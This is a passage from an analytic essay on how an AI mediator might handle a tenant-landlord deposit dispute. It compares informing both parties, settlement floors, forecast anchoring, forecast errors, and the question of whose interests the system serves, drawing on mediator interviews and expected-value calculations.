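A discount for the tenant's need is the hardest to justify. Being short of money doesn't make the tenant responsible for a worn carpet, so it shouldn't reduce what the landlord owes. But the tenant would really lose the $300 by waiting, and can consider that when deciding whether to accept an offer. The mediator should leave it out when choosing a figure to propose, but can try to make the tenant's need less urgent. If the landlord admits owing $400, for instance, the mediator can ask the landlord to pay that sum immediately, without requiring the tenant to give up the rest of the claim.

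At an event in London in June 2026, India's chief justice, Surya Kant, said that AI may predict the likely result of a lawsuit but should not predict whether mediation will succeed, because that would mean letting it read human behaviour (Choudhury, 2026, *AI can assist mediation but can never replace a human mediator*). The tenant's 80% chance is a prediction about a court, whereas a prediction that the tenant will accept $600 because the rent is due is about a person. A landlord who saw the second prediction would have little reason to offer more. An AI mediator could calculate the $460 privately for the tenant, but should keep it from the landlord and out of its own proposals.

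### Three policies for a $600 offer

Suppose the landlord now offers $600. The tenant doesn't know that the lease excludes ordinary wear and thinks the chance of winning is only 50%. By that estimate, going to court is worth $400:

*(0.5 × 1,200) − 200 = $400*

If the mediator stays silent about the law, the tenant will probably accept and feel $200 better off. But if the tenant could have afforded to wait, they will have lost $160 by accepting. The landlord may know this from earlier disputes, but both parties will look satisfied to the mediator.

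A mediator who informs both sides would explain the rule on wear and say that a tenant with this evidence has a 70–90% chance of winning. The mediator could show both of them the first four columns of this table, and only the tenant the last one:

| Chance of winning | Expected award | Tenant's walk-away value | Landlord's expected loss | Tenant's walk-away value if delay costs $300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
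| 70% | $840 | $640 | $940 | $340 |
| 80% | $960 | $760 | $1,060 | $460 |
| 90% | $1,080 | $880 | $1,180 | $580 |

With this information, a tenant who can wait has good reason to refuse $600, since court is worth more even at the bottom of the range. Any payment between $880 and $940 is better than court for both sides, wherever in the range the true chance of winning lies. But if waiting costs the tenant $300, accepting $600 is better than going to court even with a 90% chance of winning, so the information doesn't protect a tenant who can't afford to wait.

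The third policy is to refuse to draft any agreement below a floor. The mediator could set the floor at $760, the expected award minus the ordinary cost of going to court. A landlord who expects to lose $1,060 in court should prefer to pay $760. But the landlord may suspect that the tenant can't afford to sue, and walk out. The tenant would then have to go to court, which is worth only $460 after the delay. If *q* is the chance that the landlord raises the offer to $760, the floor helps the tenant on average when:

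*760q + 460(1 − q) > 600*

*q > 140 ÷ 300 ≈ 47%*

If the tenant would give up rather than sue, the alternative to $600 is no refund, and the landlord would have to give in at least 79% of the time (600 ÷ 760) for the floor to leave the tenant no worse off on average. The two could also write down the $600 deal without the mediator, so the floor would protect the tenant less but do less harm. A mediation service could measure how often landlords give in by applying a floor to randomly chosen disputes.

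A floor is easier to defend if it doesn't depend on a forecast. An AI mediator could refuse to draft a settlement that pays less than the landlord admits owing or takes away a mandatory right. In other cases, it could inform both sides and leave the decision to them. If the tenant wanted to accept less than $640, the lowest walk-away value excluding the cost of delay, the mediator could pause and have a person speak to the tenant alone.

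### The freedom to give up a claim

A floor can also stop someone who understands the law from settling for less. Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed 21 mediators, including a divorce mediator they call Ana. She said a client who wants to leave a violent marriage quickly might say, "It is worth it to me to forego certain so-called rights". Ana may take such a case if mediation can be done safely, because a court fight would keep the client married for longer.

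The researchers imagined an AI that screens couples for partner violence and stops the mediation if the risk seems too high. They concluded that it could block a victim's only workable way out. A strict minimum for the settlement terms could do the same. But another mediator, Stephen, described a husband who "wanted the wife on the street". Stephen persuaded him to accept an agreement Stephen considered fair. Ana's client had chosen to give up her rights, whereas the husband in Stephen's case was trying to take everything from his wife. A rule based only on the sum of money would treat both cases the same.

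In *Informed Consent in Mediation*, Nolan-Haley (1999) argues that mediators should follow a principle of informed consent. What the principle requires depends on where the mediation takes place, how voluntary the parties' consent is and whether they have lawyers. Nolan-Haley expects this approach to make mediation fairer, especially for people without a lawyer.

Two companies that bring lawyers to a private mediator may need little explanation of the law. A tenant who has no lawyer and was sent to mediation by a court needs much more, including the rule on wear, the likely range of awards and the legal effect of signing. An AI mediator could then ask why the tenant wants to accept $600. Needing the money by Friday is a good reason if the tenant also understands the range. If the tenant answers, "The landlord told me I have to pay for wear," they have misunderstood the lease.

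Giving people this information early may also prevent trouble later. A mediator called Ivy told Garcia Ayala and colleagues about a case that reopened after a year because one spouse had been unable to review the agreement with a lawyer and refused to sign it.

Informed consent justifies the mediator in writing down the $600 agreement, but it doesn't make the terms fair. The landlord still pays less because the tenant is short of money.

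### Neutrality and anchoring

Some mediators would object that even informing both sides is not neutral, because it helps the tenant. It does in this example, because the tenant had underestimated the claim. If the tenant had burnt the worktop and still expected to win the full $1,200, the information would help the landlord instead. Staying silent also favours one side. A floor on the settlement is harder to reconcile with neutrality because it protects only the person receiving the money. To treat both sides alike, the mediator would also need a ceiling, such as the $1,060 that the landlord expects to lose in court.

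Sophie, a divorce mediator, hopes AI can solve this problem. She told the researchers that people sometimes overestimate how well they would do in another process, and that a mediator can't tell them so, but an AI could give them a probability. Another mediator, Ella, wanted AI to draw decision trees that show people their chance of winning at each stage of a case. Of the 21 mediators, 16 were interested in an AI co-mediator that could help test whether proposals are realistic.

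But parties may not care whether the forecast comes from the mediator or from software the mediator has chosen. If giving a forecast would make the mediator less neutral, having an AI give it doesn't avoid the problem. It would be more honest to tell both sides at the start that the mediation includes a forecast, and let them decide whether they want it.

A forecast can also anchor the talks, keeping people too close to the first figure they see. A mediator called Lina described talks that stalled around a settlement figure an AI had suggested. If the forecast is $910, a tenant who would have accepted $850 may hold out for more, and a landlord who would have paid $1,000 may offer less. Showing a range may help, although each side can fixate on the end it prefers.

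The landlord's offer of nothing is an anchor too, and it produced the $600 midpoint. Garcia Ayala and colleagues warn that an AI that displays everyone's position would treat a lawyer's extreme demand as a genuine constraint, even if the lawyer made it in bad faith. If the mediator withheld its forecast to avoid anchoring the parties, the landlord's anchor would remain. If it gives the forecast with the rule and the evidence, both sides can at least check and dispute it.

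The mediator could reduce the effect by asking each side for its own estimate before showing the forecast. The researchers also suggest that an AI could answer "what if" questions, such as what would happen if one party rejected the terms. A tenant who asked this would learn that going to court is worth about $760, without the AI recommending a settlement of $910.

### When the forecast is wrong

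An error of ten percentage points in the tenant's chance of winning changes the expected award by $120. If the AI estimates 80% but the true chance is 50%, the tenant will think court is worth $760 when it is worth $400. A tenant who can wait and turns down $650 loses $250 on average. If the AI instead estimates 50% when the true chance is 80%, the tenant may accept $600 when court is worth $760. A wrong estimate could be worse than none, because a tenant who trusts the AI may see no reason to ask a lawyer. Such errors are a real risk because the best AI mediators in the simulated Chinese disputes named only about a third of the relevant legal provisions.

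Lawyers already complain about AI forecasts. Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* (2026) reports that AI has made cases harder to settle by giving clients unrealistic expectations and inaccurate or irrelevant case law. Lawyers also say that clients second-guess their advice more often. Robert (2026), in *More lawyers tackle client AI use before beginning work*, describes an Ohio firm where some clients expect the result an AI predicted, even if it contradicts the firm's advice. An employment lawyer in Ontario has had clients who wanted to bring legally invalid claims after using AI. Both firms now cover AI use in their client agreements.

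These reports don't show how often AI has prevented a settlement. They also come from lawyers, who may dislike being second-guessed even when the client is right. But Mnookin and Kornhauser had already explained why overconfidence leads to more trials. If both sides care only about the average result, a deal that each prefers to court exists only if:

*Claim × (tenant's estimate − landlord's estimate) ≤ combined costs of going to court*

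With a claim of $1,200 and court costs of $200 for the tenant and $100 for the landlord, the two can settle only if the tenant's estimate of the tenant's chance of winning is at most 25 percentage points above the landlord's. If the tenant's chatbot estimates that chance at 95%, the tenant will want at least $940. If the landlord's chatbot estimates it at 50%, the landlord will pay no more than $700. They will then go to court, although both would do better by settling for $910 if the true chance is 80%.

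Each of these chatbots was given only one side's account, so the lawyers' complaints count more against private forecasts than against a shared forecast based on both sides' evidence, like the one in Ward's Canadian proposal. However, a tenant who arrives expecting a 95% chance of winning may distrust a mediator who says 80%, so the mediator has to explain how the landlord's evidence changes the estimate.

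A mediation service should also check its forecasts against real decisions. Tenants should win about 80% of the disputes in which the AI gives them an 80% chance. But if most disputes settle, the few that reach a judge may be unusual. With the parties' permission, the service could send a random sample of settled files to experienced judges, ask how they would have ruled, and publish how often the AI was right. Until it has those results, it should show wide ranges and avoid any floor that depends on a forecast.

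### Whose interests the system serves

The people who use an AI mediator may not be the ones who pay for it. Garcia Ayala and colleagues describe a "prioritization challenge" in which an AI has to decide whose values to put first: those of the lead mediator, the co-mediator, the parties, the host institution or the paying client. Any choice, in their account, will conflict with what someone wants.

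Even two mediators working together can disagree. Caleb was mediating between Central American and Armenian students at a school and brought in a junior colleague, Jose, who shared the Central American students' background. Jose chatted with them in Spanish slang, which helped him build trust. But he also began judging what the students said, and the Armenian students withdrew. An AI enforcing Caleb's plan would have objected to the slang, while one following Jose's approach might have encouraged it.

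In the deposit dispute, a court that pays for the AI may mainly want to close the case, and a payment of $460 would do that as well as $1,060. If a large landlord pays, it saves a dollar for every dollar the tenant gives up. Neither has to tell the AI to favour anyone, because they can choose among several methods that all sound neutral:

| How the AI chooses a proposal | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Midpoint of the opening positions | $600 |
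| Midpoint of the range, counting the tenant's cost of delay | $760 |
| Midpoint of the range, leaving out the cost of delay | $910 |
| Expected award | $960 |

The choice of method changes the proposal by up to $360, and the tenant would probably not know that anyone had made that choice. A court or company should therefore publish the method and the reason for it. An independent tester could also give the system the same dispute several times, changing only the client (the landlord, the tenant or a court), to see if the proposal changes.

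Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed mediators, 16 in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates, but not the people whose disputes they handle, so the interviews can't show which method people in disputes would choose. Researchers could ask tenants and landlords, before they know which side of a dispute they will be on, which of the four methods they would want a mediator to use.
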